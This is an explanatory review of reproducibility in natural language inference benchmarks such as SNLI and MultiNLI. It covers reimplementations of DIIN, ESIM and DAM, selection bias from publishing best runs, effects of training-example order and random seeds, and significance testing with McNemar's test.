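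Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, varied only the number of candidate checkpoints, from 5 to 80, on fixed training runs that used recordings of brain activity. In one setting, the larger number raised one network's score by 6.24 points on the trials used for selection and lowered it by 1.24 points on other trials. When the training and test recordings came from different sessions, the same network gained 8.06 points on the selection trials and kept 4.47 of them on the others. Frequent checking can therefore find better weights, particularly if the selection data resemble the test data more closely than the training data do. SNLI is closer to the first setting because its training, development and test sets all come from one procedure.

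Cawley and Talbot (2010) made the general point in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. A selection score that is right on average can still mislead if it varies a lot, because the search then fits the noise in the score, just as training fits the noise in its data.

### The architecture and the number

Mirakyan and colleagues suspected that most of the remaining gap came from the optimizers and model selection. These are ways of training a network that Gong and colleagues could also have applied to ESIM, so they have little to do with whether comparing every pair of words on 448 dimensions is a good idea. The same is true of the learning rate. Setting it to a fifth of the right value makes a network look worse than it is, but the poor result isn't evidence against the design.

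The differences inside DenseNet are harder to classify. Bias terms and the order of operations are literally part of the architecture, but Gong and colleagues' argument was about the grid. If the score depended heavily on these small choices, the credit the paper gives to the grid would be doubtful. We can't tell from the reimplementation how much they mattered, because the team corrected DenseNet and the learning rate in one step.

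Gong and colleagues' own ablations, which removed or replaced one component at a time, bear more directly on the design. The full model scored 79.2% on MultiNLI's matched development set. Replacing the 448 values in each cell with a single similarity score lowered this to 75.2%, and removing the convolutions lowered it to 73.2%. These drops are large, and all the versions use the same code.

The ablations also show how much the scores depend on successful training. Without the gate that combines each word with its context, the model scored 73.5%, but without both the gate and the self-attention that supplies the context, it scored 77.7%. Gong and colleagues attribute this to self-attention making the network harder to train. They also changed the design of one layer so that they could vary its width. At 447 dimensions, one fewer than the original, the altered model scored 78.4%, and they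 wrote that they had failed to reproduce their best MultiNLI result with it.

On SNLI, the reimplementation mostly affects DIIN's place in the ranking. Its published score of 88.0% tied with ESIM. At 86.4% it would have tied with DAM, which has fewer than a tenth as many parameters, and at 87.3% it would have ranked between DAM and ESIM. Gururangan and colleagues' retrained DIIN scored 86.5%, close to the lower figure.

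The case for DIIN was stronger on MultiNLI, where its 78.8% was 6.5 points above ESIM, but Mirakyan and colleagues had no time to test it there. The ESIM score came from a reimplementation by Williams and colleagues, which had scored 1.3 points below ESIM's published accuracy on SNLI. The challenge's organizers had warned that researchers sometimes implement baselines badly or tune them less carefully than their own models. If the reimplementation also scored 1.3 points too low on MultiNLI, DIIN would still be 5.2 points ahead.

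### What the team recommended

Mirakyan and colleagues thought that the paper contained most of what a reader needs, and that its four shortcomings were common in deep learning. They recommended that authors state the default settings they rely on and the exact framework version, because defaults differ between frameworks and can change with an update. They also recommended describing any network borrowed as a component. Gong and colleagues had written their own DenseNet and the YerevaNN team had adapted someone else's, and neither matched the official versions. Their last recommendation was that authors explain how they select a model, including how often they check the development set.

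The last suggestion was to report the exact number of parameters, for each component if possible, as a kind of "checksum". A programmer who gets a different total knows at once that something in the network is wrong. A mismatch of this kind first led the team to compare the two programs.

A matching parameter count proves less, because many of the differences the team found don't change it. Learning rate, L2 penalty, dropout, activation functions and the choice of optimizer add no parameters. The check also requires an exact count, but the current version of the DIIN paper gives 4.36 million, rounded to the nearest ten thousand. Going by the paper's settings, the team had left only about a thousand bias terms out of the convolutions, so a reader checking against the rounded figure could miss the omission.

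## Five published models rebuilt on one platform

DIIN's trouble might be specific to that model. In *Neural Network Models for Paraphrase Identification, Semantic Textual Similarity, Natural Language Inference*, Lan and Xu (2018) rebuilt five models in PyTorch, a machine learning library, and ran them on the same eight datasets. The papers introducing most of these models had claimed record scores on only one or two datasets. Lan and Xu wanted to know whether the models did as well elsewhere, and how much of each gain came from design rather than tuning.

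Three of the five are InferSent, DAM and ESIM. The fourth, the Shortcut-Stacked Sentence Encoder (SSE), has three bidirectional LSTM layers, each receiving the word vectors and the output of every earlier layer. The fifth, the Pairwise Word Interaction Model (PWIM), measures the similarity of every pair of words across the two sentences, increases the weight of the best matches tenfold and passes the result through a 19-layer convolutional network.

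Besides SNLI and MultiNLI, the datasets cover paraphrases (one dataset from the question site Quora and two from Twitter), sentence similarity, and choosing sentences that answer a question. Lan and Xu ran 56 combinations of model and dataset, counting three versions of ESIM separately, and the original papers had reported results for only 15 of them.

Lan and Xu reused part of the original authors' PyTorch code for InferSent and SSE, and fully reimplemented DAM, ESIM and PWIM.

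### The scores on SNLI

The table gives test accuracies in per cent. The sequential version of ESIM processes words in order, the tree version combines them along the sentence's grammatical tree, and the combined version averages the probabilities from the other two.

| Model | Published | Rebuilt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.5 | 84.6 | +0.1 |
| SSE | 86.0 | 85.5 | −0.5 |
| DAM | 86.3 | 85.6 | −0.7 |
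| ESIM, tree | 87.8 | 86.4 | −1.4 |
| ESIM, sequential | 88.0 | 87.0 | −1.0 |
| ESIM, combined | 88.6 | 87.1 | −1.5 |
| PWIM | none | 82.2 | – |

The six models with published scores kept their order when rebuilt, but the gap between the lowest and highest scores shrank from 4.1 points to 2.5. The rebuilt DAM beat SSE by only 0.1 points, or about ten test pairs, and the combined ESIM beat the sequential one by the same margin. On MultiNLI's matched set, SSE beat DAM, 74.0% to 71.9%. ESIM's lead over DAM is firmer. It was 1.7 points in the published scores, 1.4 in the rebuilt ones, and more than three for the rebuilt models on matched MultiNLI.

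The best model on SNLI was not the best on every dataset. SSE scored highest on Quora, and PWIM, which came last on SNLI, scored highest on the smaller Twitter dataset.

The two models with reused code stayed within half a point of their published scores, and the models that Lan and Xu wrote themselves scored 0.7 to 1.5 points below theirs. This suggests that the code matters, but those two models are also the two sentence encoders, which have fewer parts to get wrong. The drops also tend to be larger for models with higher published scores, as one would expect if some of those scores were lucky. Six models are too few to separate these explanations, especially as three of them are versions of ESIM.

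### The benefit of grammatical trees

Chen and colleagues argued that grammatical trees complement the sequential ESIM, because combining the two raised accuracy from 88.0% to 88.6%. In the rebuilt models, the gain was only 0.1 points.

Averaging two models usually helps even when neither has special knowledge, so not all of the original gain came from grammar. When Chen and colleagues replaced the grammatical tree with one that ignored grammar, the combination still scored 88.2%. That leaves 0.4 points for grammar, and the sampling error of a single score on this test set is about 0.33 points.

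Lan and Xu concluded that trees help slightly or not at all on most datasets. The exceptions were the two Twitter datasets, where the combined model beat the sequential one by 1.1 and 1.8 points of F1, a score that balances missed paraphrases against false ones. They suggest that tweets contain stray fragments, such as "ever wondered", which a tree can give less weight. Trees also added one point on MultiNLI's mismatched set (73.8% to 74.8%) but only 0.1 on the matched set. Each figure comes from one run, so the mismatched gain may be due to chance.

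### ESIM's score on MultiNLI

Lan and Xu's rebuilt sequential ESIM scored 75.2% on MultiNLI's matched set, well above the 72.3% it was supposed to reproduce. But the 72.3% also came from a reproduction, which Williams and colleagues had made as a baseline for their new dataset.

ESIM's developers later ran it on MultiNLI. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2017) introduced KIM, the version of ESIM that uses WordNet, and reported plain ESIM's results for comparison.

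| Who ran ESIM | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 72.3 | 72.1 |
| Gururangan and colleagues | 74.1 | 73.1 |
| Lan and Xu | 75.2 | 73.8 |
| ESIM's developers | 76.8 | 75.8 |

The developers' figure for ESIM on the matched set is 4.5 points above the first baseline and 1.6 above Lan and Xu's, so the rebuilt ESIM fell short on MultiNLI as well. The developers had little reason to exaggerate ESIM's score, since a higher one made KIM's improvement look smaller. KIM scored 77.2%, 4.9 points above the first baseline but only 0.4 above the developers' ESIM.

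DIIN's 6.5-point lead over ESIM on the matched set shrinks to 2.0 points against the developers' figure for ESIM, so much of the apparent lead came from a weak baseline. According to the KIM paper, DIIN also had SNLI as extra training data.

### Three suspected causes

Lan and Xu suspected that their scores were lower because they had tuned the settings less for each dataset, run each model with only one random seed, and used a different toolkit from some of the original authors. The original ESIM ran on Theano and the original PWIM on Torch.

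Less tuning is the most natural explanation for scores that are lower and not just different. A model's developers search for settings that suit it on SNLI, while Lan and Xu had to train five models on eight datasets. They did find that DAM needed *gradient clipping*, which scales down weight updates that are too large, and that it helped to group sentences of similar length. PWIM improved when they changed the sign of some of its similarity measures so that they all behaved consistently.

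The use of a single seed explains less. One run is about as likely to be lucky as unlucky, so it can explain a difference in scores but not why five of six models scored lower, unless the published scores were lucky. Using one seed is understandable given how long some of the models take to train. At the speed Lan and Xu measured, one pass through SNLI's training data would take about five minutes with DAM, two hours with ESIM and nearly four days with PWIM.

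The toolkit matters because its default settings include the method for drawing a network's initial weights. In *On the Effective Use of Pretraining for Natural Language Inference*, Cases, Luong and Potts (2017) measured how much this choice can affect results on SNLI by comparing two methods in an LSTM network with attention. *Gaussian* initialization draws each weight separately from a bell curve. *Orthogonal* initialization draws whole matrices that preserve the lengths of vectors and the angles between them.

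They first ran more than 2,000 short experiments to find good learning rates and weight sizes for each kind of word vector, then trained the best configurations to completion. The table gives accuracy on the development set. "Retrofitted" vectors are adjusted so that words related in WordNet lie closer together.

| Word vectors | Gaussian | Orthogonal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.8 | 76.1 | +0.3 |
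| GloVe | 81.1 | 82.1 | +1.0 |
| word2vec | 82.0 | 81.1 | −0.9 |
| GloVe, retrofitted | 78.0 | 80.9 | +2.9 |
| word2vec, retrofitted | 78.5 | 78.7 | +0.3 |

Orthogonal initialization scored 0.8 points higher on average across the four kinds of pretrained vector, but it scored lower with word2vec. A programmer who didn't know which method the original used could easily gain or lose a point, which is about the size of Lan and Xu's shortfalls. However, the network is weaker than ESIM. Each result in the table also seems to come from one full training run, so some of these differences may be chance.

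Text preparation can also affect scores. Ghaeini, Hasan and colleagues (2018), in *DR-BiLSTM*, modified ESIM so that it encodes each sentence with the other one in memory, and reached 88.5% on SNLI. They then cleaned up words in the development and test sets that never occurred in training. They corrected misspellings with Microsoft's spell-checker, tried lower-case forms, and split words that contained a hyphen or began with "un". Accuracy rose to 88.9% with no change to the model. The accuracy of their best ensemble rose from 89.3% to 89.6%.

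The cleaning therefore raised the score by 0.4 points, almost as much as the 0.5 points by which the new architecture beat ESIM. If a paper didn't mention such a step, a careful reimplementation would score lower by the same amount. Cleaning the test data also makes the higher score hard to compare with the scores of models tested on text that still had the misspellings.

### Reruns and reimplementations

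Researchers who reran the original code generally got closer to the published scores than those who rebuilt a model. Schluter and Varab (2018) ran the original ESIM code for *When data permutations are pathological*, their study of training order, and got 87.77% on SNLI, about 23 test pairs below the published 88.0%. Glockner and colleagues got 87.9% from ESIM's available code. They also ran a close variant of SSE by the researchers who built SSE and got 86.0%, the score that Lan and Xu list for SSE.

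In *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018) ran the original code for DIIN and reimplemented DAM, ESIM and DR-BiLSTM.

The table compares these scores with the published ones. Rows marked "dev" compare development-set scores, and the others compare test-set scores. The two DAM models came from AllenNLP, a library of language models. The Allen Institute for AI maintains that version of DAM, which DAM's authors did not write.

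| Model | Who ran it | Code | Published | New | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | Glockner and colleagues | Authors' | 88.0 | 87.9 | −0.1 |
| ESIM | Schluter and Varab | Authors' | 88.0 | 87.8 | −0.2 |
| DIIN (dev) | Mirakyan and colleagues | Authors' | 88.4 | 88.3 | −0.1 |
| DIIN (dev) | Nie and colleagues | Authors' | 88.4 | 88.1 | −0.3 |
| DIIN | Gururangan and colleagues | Probably authors' | 88.0 | 86.5 | −1.5 |
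| DR-BiLSTM (dev) | Nie and colleagues | Rebuilt | 88.7 | 88.3 | −0.4 |
| DIIN, best version | Mirakyan and colleagues | Rebuilt | 88.0 | 87.3 | −0.7 |
| DAM | Lan and Xu | Rebuilt | 86.3 | 85.6 | −0.7 |
| DAM | Gururangan and colleagues | Rebuilt (AllenNLP) | 86.3 | 84.7 | −1.6 |
| DAM | Glockner and colleagues | Rebuilt (AllenNLP) | 86.3 | 84.7 | −1.6 |
| ESIM, sequential | Lan and Xu | Rebuilt | 88.0 | 87.0 | −1.0 |
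| ESIM | Williams and colleagues | Rebuilt | 88.0 | 86.7 | −1.3 |
| ESIM | Gururangan and colleagues | Rebuilt (MultiNLI project) | 88.0 | 85.8 | −2.2 |

Four of the five reruns came within 0.3 points of the published score, and most of the rebuilt models scored 0.5 to 2 points below it. The table leaves out the ESIM and KIM scores that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis apparently copied from the original papers.

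The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Gururangan and colleagues' DIIN lost 1.5 points, although they retrained it "out of the box". Schluter and Varab gave up on the same DIIN code after it stopped several hours into each run. Gururangan and colleagues took their ESIM from the MultiNLI project's code, presumably the version that Williams and colleagues wrote. It scored 0.9 points lower than Williams and colleagues' figure on SNLI and 1.8 points higher on matched MultiNLI. If the code was the same, rerunning someone's program does not guarantee a close match.

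Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote their own single-layer network in the style of InferSent, and it scored 86.1%, 1.6 points above InferSent's published 84.5%. Unlike InferSent, their network was much smaller, used the Adam optimizer, and updated its word vectors during training. The result suggests that InferSent's published score understated what a simple sentence encoder can do on SNLI, and that a simple model can also be undertuned by its own authors.

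Rebuilt scores may cluster just below the published ones partly because people tend to stop debugging once their version comes within a point, and call it comparable. When a version scores five points too low, they know something is wrong and keep looking, as the DIIN team did. The shortfalls in the table would then be smaller than those of first attempts, and few rebuilt models would beat the published scores, because people rarely keep improving a baseline that already matches.

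Nie and colleagues retrained their ESIM on sentences with the words shuffled into random order, which makes it much harder to learn anything about syntax. Accuracy on the normal development set fell from 88.2% to 86.8%. This 1.4-point loss is about the same as the difference between ESIM's published score and the score of Williams and colleagues' reimplementation. A gap of that size between two models in different papers could therefore reflect a real difference in how they treat word order, or only a difference in implementation.

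### Publishing the best run

Repeated experiments would score lower on average even if everyone wrote perfect code, provided that authors publish their best run. Suppose a group trains the same model $n$ times with different seeds, and that the scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the group publishes the highest score, the expected value of that score is

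$$\mathbb{E}[\max(s_1, \dots, s_n)] = \mu + c_n \sigma$$

where $c_n$ is a number that depends only on $n$ and grows slowly with it. Someone who repeats the experiment once and reports the result has an expected score of $\mu$, so the repeat falls short by $c_n\sigma$ on average. No one has cheated or made a mistake in the repeat. The published number was simply an estimate of the best run and not of a typical one.

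The size of the effect depends on how much scores vary between runs. On SNLI, Yang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.1 points over ten runs of their model, and the scores of Schluter and Varab's networks varied by just under 0.2 points over five random shuffles of the training data.

| Runs to choose from | $c_n$ | Expected shortfall, $\sigma = 0.1$ | Expected shortfall, $\sigma = 0.2$ |
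|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A group that selects a run by its development score and publishes that run's test score reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, because the selected run is probably still a little better than the group's average run.

Most reruns fell 0.1 to 0.3 points short of the published scores, about what choosing the best of a few runs would produce. This does not explain the results of the rebuilt models. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, a one-point shortfall would require choosing the best of about two million runs. Variation between seeds can explain only a small part of the gap between ESIM's published 88.0% and Lan and Xu's 87.0%.

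If the released code fixes the random seed, a rerun may partly recreate the original lucky run, and the reruns would then understate the effect. The standard deviations also come from other models, and ESIM's may be larger.

Choosing the best of several settings raises a score more than choosing the best of several seeds. Cases and colleagues' results suggest that scores under reasonable settings can differ by a point or more, so the best of a hundred configurations may score well above the typical one. Most of that gain is real, because the chosen model does classify new SNLI pairs better, but it comes from the search, and a rival model might gain as much from a search of the same size. When Lan and Xu gave every model a similar, modest amount of tuning, the gap between the best and the worst shrank, which is consistent with each group having tuned its own model hardest.

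Selection can also happen after the experiments. Papers that report a record are easier to publish and more likely to attract attention, and Lan and Xu chose their five models for their reported record results. Even if every group had trained its model only once, lucky scores would be overrepresented among the records, and retraining those models would give lower scores on average.

### Repeated experiments across language processing

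Repeated experiments across the field often score lower than the originals. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) collected 549 attempts to reproduce a score by repeating an earlier experiment under the same conditions. In 36 cases the attempt produced no score, for instance because the code did not work. Of the other 513 scores, only 77 matched the original exactly, while 178 were better and 258 were worse.

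About three fifths of the differences were larger than 1% of the original score, and a quarter were larger than 5%. ESIM's fall from 88.0% to 87.0% in Lan and Xu's study is a 1.1% change by this measure, which is ordinary.

If a repeat that differs were equally likely to be better or worse, 218 of the 436 differing scores should have been worse, give or take about 10. In fact 258 were worse, which is far outside that range, but scores from the same paper tend to rise and fall together, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Belz and colleagues found the imbalance hard to explain for experiments under the same conditions, though publishing the best run would produce it.

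They report that 14.03% of attempts matched exactly, or 77 out of 549. The share is 15% if only the 513 attempts that produced a score are counted. Researchers still cite the lower number. *AllSummedUp* (2025), a paper about software for evaluating summaries, describes it as the share of exact reproductions that succeed even with access to the original materials. That reading is too pessimistic because it counts every small difference as a failure. By that standard, all six of Lan and Xu's rebuilt SNLI models would fail, including InferSent, which scored 0.1 points above its published score.

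Most of the exact matches seem to come from one project that reran existing code. Martijn Wieling and colleagues took ten papers whose code or data was available and had a Master's student spend up to eight hours trying to repeat the results, with help from the papers' authors. Of 120 scores, 60 were identical, 12 were better and 22 were worse, and 26 attempts failed. Belz and colleagues' total appears to include these scores, and if so, the other studies matched exactly in only 17 of 419 cases. As with ESIM, using the original code made a close match much more likely. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), a study of reproducibility in computational social science, cites evidence that papers with open code get higher reproducibility scores, but says that researchers have hardly tested many of the other proposed remedies.

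A project by João Rodrigues and colleagues, also in the review, resembles Lan and Xu's more closely. They recreated six systems from a 2018 contest on understanding arguments, using the original code where they could. One score matched exactly, the other five were within 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ranking was the same. They then ran the systems on a corrected version of the contest's data, which removed clues to the answers that the organisers had left in by accident. The scores fell sharply, so the original results were repeatable but were not a sound measure of how well the systems understood arguments.

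## Changing only the order of the training examples

A rebuilt model can also receive its training examples in a different order from the original. A neural network processes examples in groups called *batches* and adjusts its weights after each one, so the order determines which examples share a batch and which batches come last. Developers usually shuffle the training set first, in case the file has an accidental pattern. Many also batch sentences of similar length together to reduce the padding needed to make shorter sentences match the longest one. *An Empirical Study of Mini-Batch Creation Strategies for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) was the first explicit test of how this sorting affects what a translation model learns.

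Schluter and Varab ran a similar test on SNLI and MultiNLI. ESIM's original code took seven hours longer to run than their own, so they used two simpler networks. FF/SUM, which uses a feed-forward layer and a summation step, is close to DAM. Bi/LSTM is a simplified ESIM with a single LSTM after the alignment. They trained both in batches of 512 pairs and stopped when development accuracy had not improved for four passes through the data.

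They compared the orders on the development sets to avoid overusing the test set. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The "shuffled once" row is the average of five different shuffles, and every other row comes from one run. Confidence is a score that the Bi/LSTM network gave each example when trained in the original order.

| Training order | SNLI, FF/SUM | SNLI, Bi/LSTM | SNLI gap | MultiNLI, FF/SUM | MultiNLI, Bi/LSTM | MultiNLI gap |
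|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 85.64 | 87.53 | 1.89 | 72.29 | 76.43 | 4.14 |
| Original, reversed | 82.48 | 83.92 | 1.43 | 66.71 | 69.71 | 3.00 |
| Shuffled once | 82.88 | 84.15 | 1.27 | 72.39 | 75.86 | 3.47 |
| Shuffled before every pass | 83.09 | 84.69 | 1.60 | 72.15 | 75.65 | 3.50 |
| Least confident first | 83.35 | 83.96 | 0.61 | 67.12 | 69.29 | 2.17 |
| Most confident first | 81.40 | 83.95 | 2.55 | 66.93 | 69.25 | 2.32 |
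| Shortest premise first | 83.00 | 83.74 | 0.74 | 67.56 | 70.11 | 2.55 |
| Longest premise first | 82.68 | 83.49 | 0.81 | 66.60 | 69.70 | 3.10 |
| Shortest hypothesis first | 82.61 | 83.82 | 1.22 | 67.71 | 70.03 | 2.31 |
| Longest hypothesis first | 82.42 | 83.68 | 1.26 | 66.97 | 69.77 | 2.80 |
| Shortest pair first | 82.74 | 83.69 | 0.96 | 67.11 | 70.04 | 2.92 |
| Longest pair first | 82.65 | 83.55 | 0.90 | 66.93 | 69.93 | 3.01 |

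### What the table supports

Schluter and Varab concluded that every other order lowered accuracy substantially, by about 3–4 points on SNLI and 1–6 points on MultiNLI. The SNLI figures roughly match this, with losses of 2.3 to 4.2 points. On MultiNLI, however, shuffling made little difference. A single shuffle raised FF/SUM's score by 0.1 points and lowered Bi/LSTM's by 0.6, while reshuffling before every pass lowered them by 0.1 and 0.8. The sorted and reversed orders lowered scores by 4.6 to 7.2 points.

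Random variation between shuffles is too small to explain the drop in accuracy on SNLI. Accuracy across the five shuffles had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, while the two networks trained in the original order scored 2.8 and 3.4 points above their shuffled averages. These two networks scored about as high on the test set, at 85.7% and 87.1%, as on the development set, so their development scores were not inflated by much.

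The claim about architectures is weaker. Schluter and Varab doubted the value of the more complex components because the gap between the two networks was generally smaller in the other orders. After one shuffle, the SNLI gap fell from 1.89 to 1.27 points. But the original gap comes from one run of each network, and a gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.26 points. On the SNLI test set, the gap in the original order was only 1.40 points.

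Bi/LSTM beat FF/SUM on both datasets in all twelve orders when both networks trained in the same order. The ranking can reverse if the orders differ, as FF/SUM trained in SNLI's original order beat Bi/LSTM trained in any of the other eleven.

### Possible reasons for the loss on SNLI

No published experiment has tested why the original order did better, so the explanations here are conjectures. One is that the original order may help because SNLI's training file usually lists the three hypotheses for a caption together. A batch of 512 pairs then covers about 170 captions, most with one hypothesis for each label. Whatever a network might learn from the premise alone cancels out within each group of three, which could push it to compare the premise with the hypothesis. After a shuffle, two hypotheses for the same caption have only about a one in a thousand chance of sharing a batch.

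The conjecture would also explain why shuffling had so little effect on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI training file seems to be mixed already, since its first three pairs have three different premises.

Experiments on other tasks give some indirect support to the idea that grouping related training examples can affect accuracy. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) describes work by Dua and colleagues, who trained T5 on bundles of related reading questions and got more accurate and more consistent answers. But they also changed the training objective to compare the questions in a bundle, which SNLI models do not do. In *MultiGrain* (2019), on image recognition, putting several altered copies of one picture in a batch lowered accuracy when batches were small and raised it when they were large. Unlike the three SNLI hypotheses for a premise, though, copies of a picture share a label.

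Schluter and Varab's own results count against the conjecture. Reversing the file keeps the three hypotheses for each premise side by side and hardly changes the batches. If the networks trained on all 549,367 labelled pairs, each full batch in the reversed order shares 503 of its 512 examples with a batch in the original order. Scores still fell by 3.2 and 3.6 points with the reversed file. Sorting by premise length should also keep most of the groups close together, because the three pairs in a group share a premise, but it gave scores no better than shuffling, which scatters them.

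Schluter and Varab also sorted the training examples by label, which puts the three hypotheses for a caption in different thirds of the file. They report only small drops in score as long as the examples within each label stayed in their original order, but they omitted the figures for lack of space.

That result is also surprising because a network trained this way would receive about 180,000 examples with the same label in a row, enough for more than 350 consecutive weight updates. By the end of each pass it would normally give almost every pair the last label, and its accuracy would fall towards a third. The program may have shuffled the examples again before training, in which case the network did not receive them in the order on file.

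The MultiNLI results also suggest that something besides order changed. If the whole file is mixed, its reversal is just one more random order and should score about the same as a shuffle. The reversed file scored 5.7 and 6.2 points lower. The nine sorted and reversed orders have little in common, yet all nine FF/SUM scores on MultiNLI lie within 1.1 points of one another, as do all nine Bi/LSTM scores. A fault in how the program prepared the reordered data or some hidden structure in the MultiNLI file could produce this pattern. Schluter and Varab released their code, so others could check.

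### Other programs that reorder SNLI

Results from other versions of DAM suggest that shuffling or sorting by length does not always lower SNLI accuracy by three points. Parikh and colleagues trained first on pairs in which both sentences had fewer than 20 words, then on pairs under 50 words, then on the rest, and reached 86.3% with batches of only four pairs. Lan and Xu's rebuilt DAM, which also benefited from grouping by length, scored 85.6%.

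Kim describes another reimplementation in *decomp attn* that "essentially replicates" the published results, but gives no accuracy. The code, listed in *Decomposable Attention Model for Sentence Pair Classification*, shuffles the examples by default, sorts them by premise length and then hypothesis length, and draws the batches in a new random order on every pass. This separates most hypotheses that share a caption.

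The large loss therefore seems to be specific to Schluter and Varab's setup. Their batches were 16 times larger than the default in Kim's program and 128 times larger than Parikh and colleagues', which may matter. They also used the same hyperparameters for every order. If they chose those settings while training in the original order, the other orders were at a disadvantage.

Sorting by length changes both which examples share a batch and the order of the batches. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) tests these effects separately in language models trained on speech, using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts its data better. Grouping examples of similar length lowered perplexity from 31.86 to 31.68. Presenting the same batches from short to long in the first pass changed it by 0.03, well within chance. Reversing SNLI also keeps nearly the same batches and changes their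 order, so a loss of more than three points is hard to explain by order alone.

There appears to be no direct replication of Schluter and Varab's study. They expected their findings to extend to more complex models but left this for others to test. A useful first experiment would compare the original order, an ordinary shuffle, and a shuffle of the captions that keeps each caption's three hypotheses together, with several seeds for each. If adjacent hypotheses are the cause, the caption shuffle should produce the same results as the original order. If its results match the ordinary shuffle instead, the cause is something else.

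### Ordinary variation between shuffles

Apart from the unexplained result with the original order, the five shuffles show that the choice of random order matters little on datasets this large. The standard deviation on MultiNLI was 0.08 to 0.18 points, no higher than on SNLI. Pretrained models vary about as little. The 100 BERT runs spanned only 1.2 points on MultiNLI.

Order matters much more when there are few training examples. In their BERT-large experiments, Dodge and colleagues used separate random seeds for data order and initial weights and tried every combination, up to 625 runs per task. Only the small final layer had random initial weights. The table gives the standard deviation of the validation score in points, with CoLA's correlation score multiplied by 100.

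| Task | Training examples | Only order varies | Only weights vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | 2,500 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 3,700 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 8,600 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| SST (sentiment) | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Part of the spread on the three small tasks comes from runs that failed during training and ended near the majority baseline. RTE's validation set also has only 277 examples.

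Varying both seeds adds almost nothing to varying one. If order and weights had separate effects that simply added up, their variances would add too, and RTE's total would be

$$\sqrt{6.6^2 + 6.7^2} \approx 9.4 \text{ points}$$

instead of 6.9. The score evidently depends on the particular combination, so a good order for one set of initial weights may be a poor one for another. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the same pattern for a language model with 300 million parameters trained from scratch. The standard deviation of its loss was 0.0072 when only the order changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed and 0.0082 when both did, with five runs for each. The paper cites earlier evidence that a small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation between runs.

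Dodge and colleagues also argued that some orders are better than others whatever the initial weights. For each task, they found a significant difference between the best order and the worst. But picking the best and worst of 25 orders after seeing the scores would give a p-value of about 0.01 even if all the orders were equally good, and the p-values for the three small tasks were close to that, between 0.003 and 0.011. The evidence is much stronger on SST, where the p-value was about 0.00001.

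Current models are just as sensitive when they train on a few hundred examples. Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, fine-tuned Flan-T5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to translate from English into Afrikaans, German or Filipino. For each model and language they drew ten sets of training sentences and trained on each set with ten seeds, which shuffled it differently. They then split the variance of the 100 scores into a part within the sets, which they attributed to order, and a part between the sets. With $p_{ij}$ the score for set $i$ and shuffle $j$, and $\bar{p}_i$ the average for set $i$, the share due to order is

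$$\frac{\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(p_{ij}-\bar{p}_i)^2}{\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(p_{ij}-\bar{p})^2}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of all 100 scores. The share ranged from 53% to 90% with 100 training sentences and from 65% to 94% with 500. The averages of ten runs differ a little by chance, so the share would be about 91% even if all ten sets were equally useful. In the most extreme cases, then, the choice of sentences made no detectable difference. The seed may also have changed other random elements of training, such as dropout, so order may not deserve all the credit.

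In a closer look at Filipino, Flores and colleagues trained on one sentence at a time. With one shuffle, the word *panalangin* ("prayer") appeared at step 91, and the model used it wrongly in 253 of 1,012 test translations, even after several more passes through the data. With another, the word appeared at step 14, and the model did not make this mistake. The main experiments used batches of eight, and Flores and colleagues expect that larger batches could reduce the effect of order.

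## How large a gain in accuracy has to be

Retraining the same model on SNLI usually changes its score by 0.1 to 0.2 points, and many reported gains are not much larger. Yang and colleagues list ESIM and DIIN at 88.0%, MwAN at 88.3%, CAFE at 88.5% and SAN at 88.6%. The last three, all from 2018, compare the words of the two sentences in more elaborate ways than ESIM does. The difference between 88.0% and 88.6% is 59 test pairs.

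### The error in one score

The standard error of an 88% score on SNLI comes from treating the test set as a random sample of $n$ pairs and the model's true accuracy as $p$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{9824}} \approx 0.33 \text{ points}$$

About 95% of such samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors, or 0.64 points, of the true accuracy. A published 88.0% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy from 87.4% to 88.6%, a range that includes all four scores in the series.

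This margin is too wide for comparing two models on the same test set. If the test pairs happen to be easy, both models score higher, and the shared increase cancels out of the difference between their scores.

### McNemar's test

The standard way to compare two classifiers on the same examples is *McNemar's test*, which uses only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Let $b$ be the number that only the new model gets right and $c$ the number that only the old one gets right. If the models are equally accurate, each of these examples is like a fair coin toss, so $b - c$ has an average of 0 and a variance of about $b + c$. The test statistic is

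$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Two equally accurate models produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and researchers conventionally call a gap *significant* when its value is above 3.84.

Suppose exactly one of two models is right on 10% of SNLI's test pairs, which is 982 pairs. The standard deviation of $b - c$ is then $\sqrt{982} \approx 31$ pairs, and a significant gap is at least 1.96 times that, or about 62 pairs. The new model would have to be right on at least 522 of the 982 pairs, against 460 for the old model, which is a gain of 0.63 points. With a gain of 0.3 points, the split is about 506 to 476, and $\chi^2$ is only 0.92.

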